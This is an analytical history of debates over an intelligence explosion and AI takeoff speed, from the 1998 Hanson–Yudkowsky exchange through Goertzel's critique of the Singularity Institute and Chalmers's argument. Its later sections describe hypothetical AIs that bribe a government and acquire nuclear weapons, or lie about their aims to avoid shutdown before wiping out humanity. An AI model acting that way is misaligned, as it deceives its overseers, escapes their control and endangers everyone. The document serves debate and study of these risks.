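The exchange became more precise after Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, objected that positive feedback was nothing new and did not by itself suggest a break with history. He then restated Yudkowsky's view in symbols. $P$ is computing power, $O$ is how well optimised the AI's code is, $I$ is its intelligence, and a prime marks a rate of change. An AI that worked only on its intelligence would get

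$$I' = C(P, O, I)$$

where the function $C$ gives its rate of success. Similar functions, $A$ and $B$, cover work on power and optimisation. Yudkowsky (1998), in a forwarded *AI big wins* message, answered "Exactly", with one small reservation about the form of the functions.

He assumed that early AIs would be no use at chip research, so he held $P$ fixed and added up the successive gains in intelligence. He expected the total to be either small, which he called a bottleneck, or large, which he called a breakthrough. To see why, suppose the first gain is 1 and each later gain is $k$ times the one before. The total is then $1/(1-k)$, which is 2 if $k$ is 0.5, 10 if $k$ is 0.9 and 100 if $k$ is 0.99. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Only a narrow range of $k$ therefore separates a modest total from an unlimited one. However, the sum doesn't show how long the gains take, and $k$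 can fall as the easy gains run out.

Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that for "any reasonable function" the equation $y' = f(y)$ gives a curve that is either flat or sharp. This is false. If $y' = \sqrt{y}$ and $y$ starts at 1, then $y = (1 + t/2)^2$, which keeps growing without stalling or exploding and reaches 36 after ten years and 121 after twenty.

He thought a realistic model of technology under rising intelligence was $x' = e^x$, where $x$ is the level of technology and reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson pointed out that the general form is $x' = ae^{b(x+c)}$, and that substantial growth could still take centuries. If $x$ starts at zero, it reaches infinity after $e^{-bc}/(ab)$ years. With $c = 0$, that is one year if $a = b = 1$, but a thousand years if $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$.

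Hanson then put his first lesson into the same terms. Suppose every successful idea makes the AI 10% better. A better AI gets through each idea faster, but it wisely starts with the easiest ones, so each new idea takes more work than the last. He didn't say how much more, and the answer turns out to matter a great deal. If the first improvement takes a month and speed rises by 10% each time:

| Extra work needed for each new improvement | Time to become about 100 times better | What happens after that |
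|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | Infinite ability at 22 months |
| 10% | 49 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 15% | 172 months | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

Yudkowsky wrote, "Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" He accepted it for an AI at one level of intelligence, but he cared about whether the AI could reach the next level. He compared this to climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who cannot reach the next rung after four tries will almost certainly not reach it after sixteen. In a second forwarded message (1998), he explained that an AI whose intelligence jumps can write a new list of ideas, and that an AI that can't has hit a bottleneck.

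He also answered the lesson about society, arguing that human progress is steady because a society mixes many ordinary minds with a few geniuses. If all physicists had the same ability, they would not discover Newtonian gravity until they were all Newtons, and they would then be stuck until they all became Einsteins. He admitted that an AI would not necessarily be so uniform.

Hanson replied that programmers also try the most promising architectural changes first. On 28 September he wrote that people also add new ideas to their lists and reorder them, and that this had rarely led to faster-than-exponential growth. By then he thought the two of them were repeating themselves. They disagreed, without evidence on either side, about whether a smarter AI's new list would begin with easy ideas again. If it did, the extra work in the table would keep dropping back to zero.

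### How they restated each other

Hanson's restatement in symbols was careful, and Yudkowsky accepted it. Two weeks earlier, Hanson had less carefully described the view he was criticising as sudden "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky had not given a figure in weeks, and he had allowed for an AI that stayed at human level for years. But on 18 September he wrote that, with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project, he could probably build an AI with better-than-human scientific abilities within five years. The Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later", a range that includes Hanson's few weeks.

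That message is one of fifteen by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that Hanson later put on a web page. In it, Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's criticism of the doubling sequence from 1996. Hanson had noted that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware. Yudkowsky had used the sequence as the argument itself in 1996, but he now called it an illustration and agreed that it "does not describe a plausible situation".

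The same page has Yudkowsky's parody of the whole debate, written in the style of the King James Bible. In it, Hanson says that the Singularity is unlike any law of economics he knows and will therefore be rapid but knowable, "like all other revolutions". The parody gets Hanson's conclusion roughly right but leaves out his three lessons, so he seems to be relying on professional habit. Yudkowsky also made fun of himself, as a man who exalted the Singularity because he loved intelligence.

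Yudkowsky's serious summary of his opponents, written the day before, was less fair. He wrote, for example, that they assumed people in the twentieth century lived at the fastest possible rate of change, but Hanson expected growth to speed up. In a reply of 18 September, Hanson (1998) asked Yudkowsky to say what he meant by "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining", and suggested measuring intelligence by the income it could earn. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, had asked a related question about what machines would be better at when they were designed by other machines to be better. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence is defined by its ability to remake the world.

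Vinge's own contribution disappointed Hanson. Vinge had reduced his claim to two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that the progress it made would be harder to understand than any before. He listed a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity as possibilities. He ranked a "very hard takeoff" through widely distributed computing as most likely, followed by no singularity because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This summary omits Vinge's point about understanding, but Hanson was right that Vinge had not defended his views on speed.

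### Plans for an institute

A year later, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed putting the theory into practice. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called for an institute that would fund a seed AI, "initially dumber than human", and set a target of 2010 or preferably 2005. He stressed that this was a deadline, not the most likely date. He feared that nanotechnology, the manufacture of things molecule by molecule, would produce weapons able to wipe out humanity.

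The plan assumed a lot of human labour. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies would sell it as a tool for finding bugs and cutting the cost of programming. The profits would attract an industry to improve the AI. The institute would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, and that "a few simple principles" would not be enough, although in 1998 he had put much more weight on a few big insights.

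After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that most of the plan was obsolete. The institute no longer planned to use open source, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. He had reduced the long timeline to three stages of a seed AI designed by a private research team.

### The SL4 message of 5 August 2001

In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) described those stages to the SL4 list. Most of the message covers very small steps. The AI's parts must first work separately, then together produce one thought that the programmers planned in advance. Later the AI must form a concept such as "three billiard balls", then "three", and eventually "number", which he expected to be extremely difficult. He guessed that someone could teach the AI noughts and crosses about halfway through these steps.

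The three stages come near the end:

- **Stage I** is the work of building general intelligence. The AI already modifies itself, but unintelligently, by using rules of thumb to improve its rules of thumb as Eurisko did.
- **Stage II** begins when the AI applies its general intelligence to its own design. It comes to understand how it works and rewrites itself in machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly.
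- **Stage III** brings its skills up to human level, especially its skill at design, or gives it more hardware, until it reaches the Singularity.

Stages I and II overlap considerably, because programmers start working towards deliberate self-modification before general intelligence is complete. Stage III would probably be the quickest. It might need more human input than the others, but people would be teaching the AI instead of programming it.

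Yudkowsky then defined a hard takeoff to mean that an AI has begun to climb a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. The definition has no time limit, so an AI that climbed unaided for twenty years would count, although that would be a soft takeoff by LessWrong's later definition. An AI that rose just as far in a week would not count if programmers were fixing it every day. Yudkowsky added that the term does "NOT" refer to whatever happens once an AI starts modifying its own code or finishes stage II, although he allowed that a hard takeoff might happen then.

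When would such a takeoff begin? He gave three answers, for three purposes:

| Standpoint | What to assume |
|---|---|
| Conservative | Humanlike intelligence arrives only in stage III, after a great deal of work, so a takeoff comes late |
| Safety-minded | A takeoff could conceivably begin in stage II or even stage I |
| Unconstrained | A takeoff probably begins after the AI thinks in a humanlike way, but well before it is as capable as a human |

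The conservative answer is about when humanlike intelligence arrives and only implies a late takeoff. The unconstrained answer is his actual guess, which ties takeoff to a level of ability without naming a stage. For the safety-minded answer, he thought he could build many things that "should be *sufficient*" for a hard takeoff, but admitted he couldn't tell which of them were necessary, so he couldn't promise that nothing would happen until he had built them all. He therefore wanted the safety work finished before takeoff. At the very least, he wanted the AI to already have a goal of keeping its ascent under control.

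### "It rewrites its code, then becomes a god overnight"

People often summarise Yudkowsky's view in roughly these words. Each part of the summary differs from the 2001 message, but he had written things that encouraged nearly all of it.

| Part of the summary | The 2001 message | What encouraged the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does it alone | People build it through the early stages and teach it in stage III | The takeoff itself needs no significant human help |
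| Rewriting its code sets it off | It modifies itself from stage I, and this does not define a takeoff | He called the next task after the move to machine code "essentially the Singularity" |
| It becomes a god | It passes human intelligence "by a significant margin" | In 1998 he predicted "billions of times human intelligence" |
| It happens overnight | He gives no duration | In 1998 he expected a successful run to take a few hours at most |

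The summary's worst mistake is about the cause. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that running an optimising compiler on itself "doesn't go to infinity", so he never thought that rewriting code was enough. But he did then expect an AI to "go all the way" once it understood its own architecture. In 2001 he placed that understanding in stage II, after which a good deal of teaching might still follow. In his warning about the definition, he was therefore correcting his own earlier view as well as his readers' version of it.

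"Overnight" is a fairer reading. Readers of the list in 1998 had seen him give a range that started at one hour. He had also written there that humanity "passed the point of no return in 1996", and that he believed in the Singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it". He marked some of his later steps as guesses and often wrote that he was not certain, but readers were much more likely to remember the hour than the ten years he had allowed for an AI stuck at human level.

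## AGI builders against the Singularity Institute, 2007 to 2015

The mailing-list arguments were about a machine that nobody was close to building. From 2007 on, researchers who wanted to build such a machine responded to the Singularity Institute at greater length. They accepted that machines might one day surpass people, but disputed how suddenly this would happen and how confidently anyone could predict the result.

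### Hall on the limits of human-level machines

Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) addressed the "bootstrap fallacy", sceptics' name for the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. The sceptics could point to half a century of failures. Lenat's AM and Eurisko had come closest to succeeding, but then stalled. There was also a theoretical reason for doubt, because a program learns quickly only if it starts with strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions restrict what it can learn.

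Hall asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, from which a program could keep improving itself indefinitely. A program that reached human level would not necessarily have reached universality. Chimpanzees are intelligent but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and humans might have a similar limit.

He kept this question apart from speed. Ten years after the first human-level AI, he calculated, the same software on hardware of the same price would run 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But it would still be the same mind. If there were ideas it could never grasp, it would only reach that limit sooner. (The factor of 1,000 assumes that computers double in speed every year. With the two-year doubling in Yudkowsky's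 1996 sequence, ten years would give a factor of 32.)

Hall still concluded that unlimited improvement is possible, and he found the history of science the most convincing evidence. A single scientist forgets, grows old and may cling to a wrong theory for life, but the scientific community keeps replacing its theories, and Hall saw no upper limit to what it can learn. He argued that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could build one that works like the whole community.

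A takeoff would therefore not begin with the first human-level machine, but only once there was a community of machines at the level of research scientists. Hall thought the average person might fall just short of universality. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. He also expected people to need years to turn a theory of the mind into working software, and predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He seems to have had the order wrong, since programming became one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems could do much of.

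Hall concluded that a takeoff would be slower than Vinge and Bostrom had feared, but he didn't estimate how much slower. As Solomonoff had noted in 1985, the owner of one artificial scientist can copy it, so a community of them might follow as soon as hardware was cheap enough. But a thousand copies of one mind would share its blind spots. Hall thought science often escapes dead ends because a maverick defies everyone else, and copying one mind would not by itself produce mavericks.

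### A request for 25 million dollars

Goertzel had closer ties to the Institute than Hall did. In 2008 the Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, paid for the start of OpenCog, and for a while he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute. He was still one of its advisers in October 2010, when he published a blog post about the cost of building an "AGI toddler" (Goertzel 2010). He wanted 33 people and about $5 million a year for five years to carry out a design from a 900-page book he had just finished co-writing.

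Many of the comments were about whether he would destroy the world. One commenter was glad that he didn't have the money, because nobody had yet solved Friendly AI, the Institute's term for AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for humans. Another called the builders' approach "practically guaranteed" to end in catastrophe. A third apologised for hoping he would change his mind or fail, but said that "humanity's existence just appears a bit more important" than his life's work.

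The harshest comparison came from a commenter called nick012000, who supposed that Goertzel was 99.9% sure his AI would be safe. The remaining 0.1% chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 6 million expected deaths, which the commenter called the moral equivalent of committing the Holocaust. Someone replied that about 50 million people die every year, so an AI that prevented half of those deaths would still do more good than harm.

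The first calculation counts the harm of building the AI but not the benefit, and the second takes the benefit for granted. If the chance of extinction were 10%, the expected deaths would be 600 million, and an AI that saved 25 million people a year would need 24 years to save that many. The result depends almost entirely on the probability of disaster, which neither commenter could measure.

Goertzel complained that the Institute's supporters always began by claiming to know that an AGI without a guarantee of safety would almost certainly kill everyone. When he asked for the argument, they said only that he couldn't be sure it wouldn't. He was right that these are different claims, but the weaker one may be enough to justify caution even if nobody can defend the stronger one.

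### Goertzel's reconstruction

On 29 October, Goertzel (2010) answered at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he objected to "highly likely".

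He also reported the Holocaust comparison, attributing it to someone who probably had no direct connection with the Institute. But he left out the calculation behind it, so his readers saw an insult without the reasoning.

Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for the Scary Idea. He therefore put one together from what he had heard and read, and stressed that he was not quoting any particular thinker. It had four ingredients:

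| Ingredient | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them | He doubted it, because human values have kept changing, take many forms and seem robust |
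| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and the path to that level would be fairly gradual |
| A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably Friendly would very likely produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist | He had no strong sense of the odds, and expected experiments with early AGIs to show what they depend on |

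He wrote that he agreed much less with the last three than with the first. He thought only the second was simply false, and that nobody knew enough to be so confident about the third and fourth.

He granted that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises as he summarized them do not make it "highly likely". In his summary, an AGI without a provably Friendly design will "probably" have a hard takeoff, which will "probably" produce a mind that does not keep humans around. If each "probably" means 70%, the chance of both is 49%. For the combined chance to reach 90%, each step would need to be about 95% certain.

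The reconstruction also makes disaster depend on a hard takeoff. A commenter on Goertzel's funding post had already objected that even in a soft takeoff, an AGI might behave nicely until it was powerful enough to wipe people out. Goertzel's doubts about hard takeoff do not apply to that version of the argument.

His best objection, made in the comments on the funding post, is that the first ingredient isn't relevant because programmers don't pick minds at random. They would be building one as an outgrowth of human intelligence and intending it to do good. The objection doesn't settle whether they would succeed, so the argument has to rest on how hard it is to give a machine the right values.

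Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe in advance, because a proof would require a precise definition of safety, which nobody has, and would rest on current physics, which scientists may revise. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a self-modifying design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

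### Build first, decide later

In place of a proof, Goertzel offered a sequence of his own:

1. Build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study them by experiment, looking at their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Use the results to work out a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
4. Let humanity decide together what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI capable of hard takeoff, pause AGI development, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check.

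This is a staged model used as a work plan. Its safety depends on the third ingredient in the table, because a toddler that takes off during step 2 would end the plan. If a takeoff can't begin until a machine has visibly matched a very bright human, researchers have time to study weaker machines first. In 2001 Yudkowsky had thought it prudent to assume a takeoff could begin much earlier, though he didn't think that was likely.

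Step 4 also conflicts with what Goertzel wrote a few paragraphs later. He listed a pause as one of humanity's options, but then said that "the race is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he was right, a theory showing that AGI development was too dangerous to continue might have no effect even if it arrived in time.

### The replies on LessWrong

LessWrong readers discussed the post in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One found it odd that Goertzel had needed to construct the argument himself, because his version was "completely congruent" with what they had been reading on the site. But when others asked for a link to one clear written argument, nobody could provide one. The closest things were a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and a blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, whose title indicates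 that it leaves out the reasons.

Yudkowsky's post on the fragility of value had the same gap. In the post, Yudkowsky wrote that its defence relies on 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and would take more than a day to summarise, as Goertzel pointed out to his commenters.

One reader thought Goertzel had misdescribed the second ingredient. The worry, in this reader's view, was mainly that programmers would fail to give a machine roughly human values, and less that those values would drift once the machine had them. The reader wrote that most AGI programmers underestimated how complex those values are and went for "hacky" solutions. Goertzel's defence was that human values survive change, which addresses the worry about drift but does not help a programmer write the values down.

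Readers also argued over Yudkowsky's description of disaster as "the default case". One compared the situation to knocking down a beehive, where you get stung by default unless you wear a bee-keeping suit. A critic answered that any new program crashes by default, yet software companies manage by testing. Defenders of the Institute replied that a self-improving AI could take off during the test. They also argued that although it might repair most of its own bugs, it would not repair one in its goals, because by those goals nothing would be wrong.

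Several readers looked for a compromise. One suggested having the AI hand each new version of itself to researchers for inspection instead of running its own improvements. This might keep a project a year ahead of a reckless competitor. If the project waited for a complete proof, it could easily fall behind, and the proof would not protect anyone from the competitor's AI.

Goertzel had also claimed that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil knew the Institute's view well and rejected the Scary Idea. He was right about Hanson, who had commented under Yudkowsky's post on fragile values that he still disagreed with its conclusion. A LessWrong reader asked for evidence about Bostrom, and someone cited Bostrom's paper on the ethics of advanced AI, which urges caution. The first reader pointed out that Goertzel urged caution too, and that the question was whether Bostrom thought projects like OpenCog would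 probably end the human race.

Five years later, in a long review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom considered terrible outcomes, such as the extermination of all humans, "very likely" unless a superintelligence met extremely particular conditions. That view is close to the Scary Idea, so either Bostrom had changed his mind or Goertzel had been wrong to count him as an ally in 2010.

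### The dialogue of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, began an exchange with Goertzel in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with a list of points on which Muehlhauser thought they agreed: AGI was likely this century, it would completely transform the world "after a slow or hard takeoff", it might be an existential risk or the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and a good result would take careful effort. The wording leaves the speed of takeoff open, so Muehlhauser was not treating a hard takeoff as a premise everyone had to accept first.

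Goertzel repeated his request for a written argument. Michael Anissimov, of the Institute's staff, had promised him a rigorous one after Goertzel's 2010 post, but it had not appeared. Goertzel would have accepted careful philosophical prose like that in David Chalmers's recent paper on the singularity.

Muehlhauser answered, "I have the same complaint", and said he wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier. He offered *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper he had co-written, as the Institute's latest statement. The paper argued that there was a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel found its main claims agreeable and rather unoriginal, and pointed out that it did not argue for the Scary Idea.

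The 2010 reconstruction was therefore a fair account of views that the Institute's writers had published piecemeal and its supporters held, though it misstated the point about fragile values and left out the danger in a slow takeoff. It also made a stronger claim than the Institute's own formal paper, which argued that disaster was possible, not that it was highly likely. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the missing argument bothered him less than the Institute's core positions, some of which he thought were almost certainly wrong. He suspected that nobody had written up the argument because it had holes.

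Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed most clearly about goals. Muehlhauser asked Goertzel to imagine a machine far more capable than people whose goal was to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it unlikely that the machine would change this goal. Goertzel doubted that such a machine could exist. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so he expected any real mind to run partly on unconscious processes shaped in part by its surroundings. He thought such a mind would tend to drift away from stupid goals. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the Institute had none for the opposite view.

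Drift would not necessarily help Goertzel, however, because surroundings that can pull a mind away from a stupid goal might also pull it away from a kind one. He needed the drift to go mostly in a good direction, and for that he relied on an intuition that some goals are "out of sync with the Cosmos".

Muehlhauser held a similar dialogue that year with Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who was building an AGI system called NARS. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. On this view, an AGI's goals depend on its experience as well as its initial design, so making it safe depends partly on how it is educated.

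In February 2012, Goertzel offered his own alternative to a proof in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt 2012). Goertzel and Pitt thought that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee a friendly AGI. They denied that the only choices left were throttling AGI development or plunging recklessly into the unknown, and looked for ways to improve the odds of a friendly outcome.

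### Semi-hard takeoff

In *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel (2014) wrote that he thought an intelligence explosion probable but a hard takeoff unlikely. He expected a semi-hard takeoff, in which an AGI would go from slightly below human level to massively superhuman over a few years, with human help.

In Goertzel's example, an AGI makes a fortune trading futures and buys off the leaders of Azerbaijan, which becomes its stronghold. The country gets rich on software, patents and financial deals, attacks nobody, and acquires nuclear weapons for self-defence. The AGI pays and educates people to work for it while it does research to make itself smarter. Goertzel did not believe the United States would risk a world war to stop a peaceful country from getting rich. In other versions the AGI would not need a plan, because governments and companies would compete to use it as much as they could.

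He contrasted this with "foom", in which an AI goes from subhuman to superhuman intelligence "in 5 minutes or some other remarkably short period of time". He objected that someone would probably notice if the machine ordered a lot of hardware or used the network strangely. A commenter later replied under the post that AI systems often run for months while the researchers go home and sleep, and that researchers who wanted a takeoff would not shut the machine down.

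Five minutes is at the extreme end of the range Goertzel's opponents allowed. LessWrong's definition of a hard takeoff extends to months, and Yudkowsky's 2001 definition sets no time limit. An argument against the five-minute version therefore does not address most hard takeoffs. In a six-month takeoff, people would have time to notice the hardware orders but might be unable or unwilling to act on them, as in Goertzel's own scenario, where everyone can see what is happening in Azerbaijan and nobody stops it.

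The scenario also undermines the last step of his 2010 plan, in which humanity would study early AGIs and then choose whether to go further. By 2014 he thought only a worldwide anti-AI dictatorship or a war that destroyed modern society could prevent a semi-hard takeoff. He was still fairly relaxed, because he doubted the AGI would want to kill anyone. He worried more about the years when an AGI would be near human level, because it would still need people's help and might bargain for it by doing things that some humans want but that harm others.

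Goertzel, who advocated the idea of a semi-hard takeoff, reported in the 2015 review that Bostrom expected the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI to last years more probably than decades. Goertzel tended to agree. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and Goertzel thought that 16-year gap was much too long.

His remaining complaint, which he had also made in 2010, was that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had arguments showing that the worst outcomes were possible, but often talked as if they had shown them to be likely. He also thought they treated the dangers of reward-maximising AI as dangers of AI in general. He preferred to think of intelligence as something that develops together with its surroundings and can outgrow its original goals.

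### Raising a machine like a child

The Institute's supporters also had a simplified picture of the AGI builders, in which the builders expected to raise a machine like a child and trusted that it would turn out well. The builders had given them good reason to believe the first part. Goertzel's funding post described his approach as "Build an AGI toddler first, then teach it". According to The New Atlantis (2009), the title of his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference the Institute hosted, included "Virtual Pets, Robot Children". In the 2012 dialogue, he said he expected OpenCog to begin as an "idiot savant childlike mind" that people would have to educate.

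The idea of programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it was also older than either camp. Hall recounts that Turing proposed it in 1950, because writing an adult mind directly would take sixty programmers fifty years. Hall estimated that teaching would take less than 1% of that work.

The second half of the picture is less fair to Goertzel. He told a commenter on the funding post that his team would program the AGI with initial values, including ethical principles about how to treat humans, before teaching it and watching how it developed. One of his admirers in the same discussion came closer to the caricature, expecting an AI that was anything like a human to bond with its creators in a way that would guide its development. The admirer still recommended a team of psychologists and a big red "TERMINATE" button.

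A better objection is that an AI's good behaviour early on may reveal little about how it will behave once it is powerful. The commenter who doubted that anyone would be watching the AI also imagined one that wants as many smiley faces as possible. While it is weak, it makes its researchers smile by doing well on toy problems. Near human level, it lies about its aims because it knows people could shut it down. Once it is strongly superhuman, it wipes out humanity and fills the universe with smiley faces. Goertzel's plan could catch this AI only in the middle stage, when it has begun to lie and people can still switch it off. That stage might last for years in a semi-hard takeoff, but in a five-minute takeoff it would end before anyone had questioned the AI.

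## The argument as premises and as a growth rate, 2010 to 2014

Goertzel had asked the Singularity Institute for something like David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers wrote the case for an intelligence explosion as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could name the premise they thought was false. Yudkowsky in 2013 and Bostrom in 2014 instead asked how fast a machine's intelligence would grow.

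### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers defined three levels of ability:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

His argument then has three premises, each with a name, and a conclusion:

1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
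2. *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose limits to make the premises easier to defend, and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends, such as Yudkowsky's from 1996, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

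A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. The definition has to be this narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which nobody could deny.

Chalmers thought that lack of motivation and active prevention were the most likely defeaters, though he wasn't sure that either would occur. When he discussed the question at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to stop AI research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop advanced AI first.

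The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an account that IEET published, that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++. That may be a fair criticism of the talk, but the published paper defines all three. Pigliucci also summarised the equivalence premise as "There will soon be AI", but in the paper, AI that took three hundred years to arrive would still satisfy that premise.

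Chalmers defended the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that anything that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer can do what a brain does, because the brain relies on special quantum processes. Chalmers answered that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since his argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle had objected that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers avoided that dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

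The extension premise depends on what Chalmers called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily refine it to have cleverer children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because making the copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it smarter. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. He thought that emulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method, even if emulation was not one itself.

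### From AI+ to AI++

To support the amplification premise, Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a proof by induction, which proves something for a whole series by showing that it holds for the first member and carries over from each member to the next. The first AI+ machine is AI₁, its maker is AI₀, and $\delta$ is the difference in intelligence between them. If each machine builds a successor that is smarter by at least $\delta$, the series eventually reaches superintelligence.

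Suppose the makers score 100 on some scale and AI₁ scores 110. The next machines then have to score at least 120, 130 and so on. If the best machine AI₁ can build scores 115, the series stops there.

The proof therefore depends on whether each machine can build the next one. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and gave three ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or the returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on.

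If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, steady gains of 10% per generation will reach it in 49 generations. Each generation would have to take about seven months for all 49 to fit into thirty years. If the gains instead halve with each generation, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the series.

Chalmers needed the thesis to hold for only one type of system, for perhaps a hundred generations. He also argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average human would design nothing of importance. This shows that a somewhat better designer can produce something far more valuable. But the thesis requires the advantage to carry over to the next generation, and the example doesn't show this because Turing's computer was not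 a better designer than Turing.

Chalmers also combined the intelligence explosion with the speed explosion of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky. If machines produced successors twice as fast and 10% more intelligent every two subjective years, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four calendar years. He accepted that physics rules this out, but thought that both might still go far beyond human levels.

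In this combination, nearly all the early gain is in speed. After ten generations the machines are about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The tenth generation takes 34 hours. The 49th, which would make them 100 times as intelligent, would have to design and build its successor in about a fifth of a microsecond. If manufacture sets a minimum time for each generation, that gain in intelligence takes much longer than four years.

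Chalmers restated the argument in terms of two abilities for people who doubt that "intelligence" is a single, measurable thing. The first, $G$, has to amplify itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. The second, $H$, is something people care about that rises with $G$. For example, $G$ might be programming ability and $H$ scientific ability. He noted that whether two abilities rise together is a separate question for each pair, so an explosion in programming ability could bring one in scientific ability without making anybody wiser or happier.

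### Replies and a parody

Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on his paper. He counted about fifteen as supporting the idea or sympathetic to it, and about seven as wholly sceptical. Only three of the sceptics engaged with his premises in detail.

One of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements can go on forever without passing a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step has to be at least $\delta$. This answers the claim that the proof is invalid, but McDermott can still deny that each machine will be able to take a step that large, which the definitions don't establish.

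Hanson had the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that scores rising by three points a decade would gain 90 points in 300 years, which would reach AI+ at most. He thought economic and cultural growth might be more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to produce a gap like that between humans and mice within centuries. Hanson's objection still identified a weakness in the loose time limits, which make the premises easier to defend but also give slower kinds of progress more time to reach the same result.

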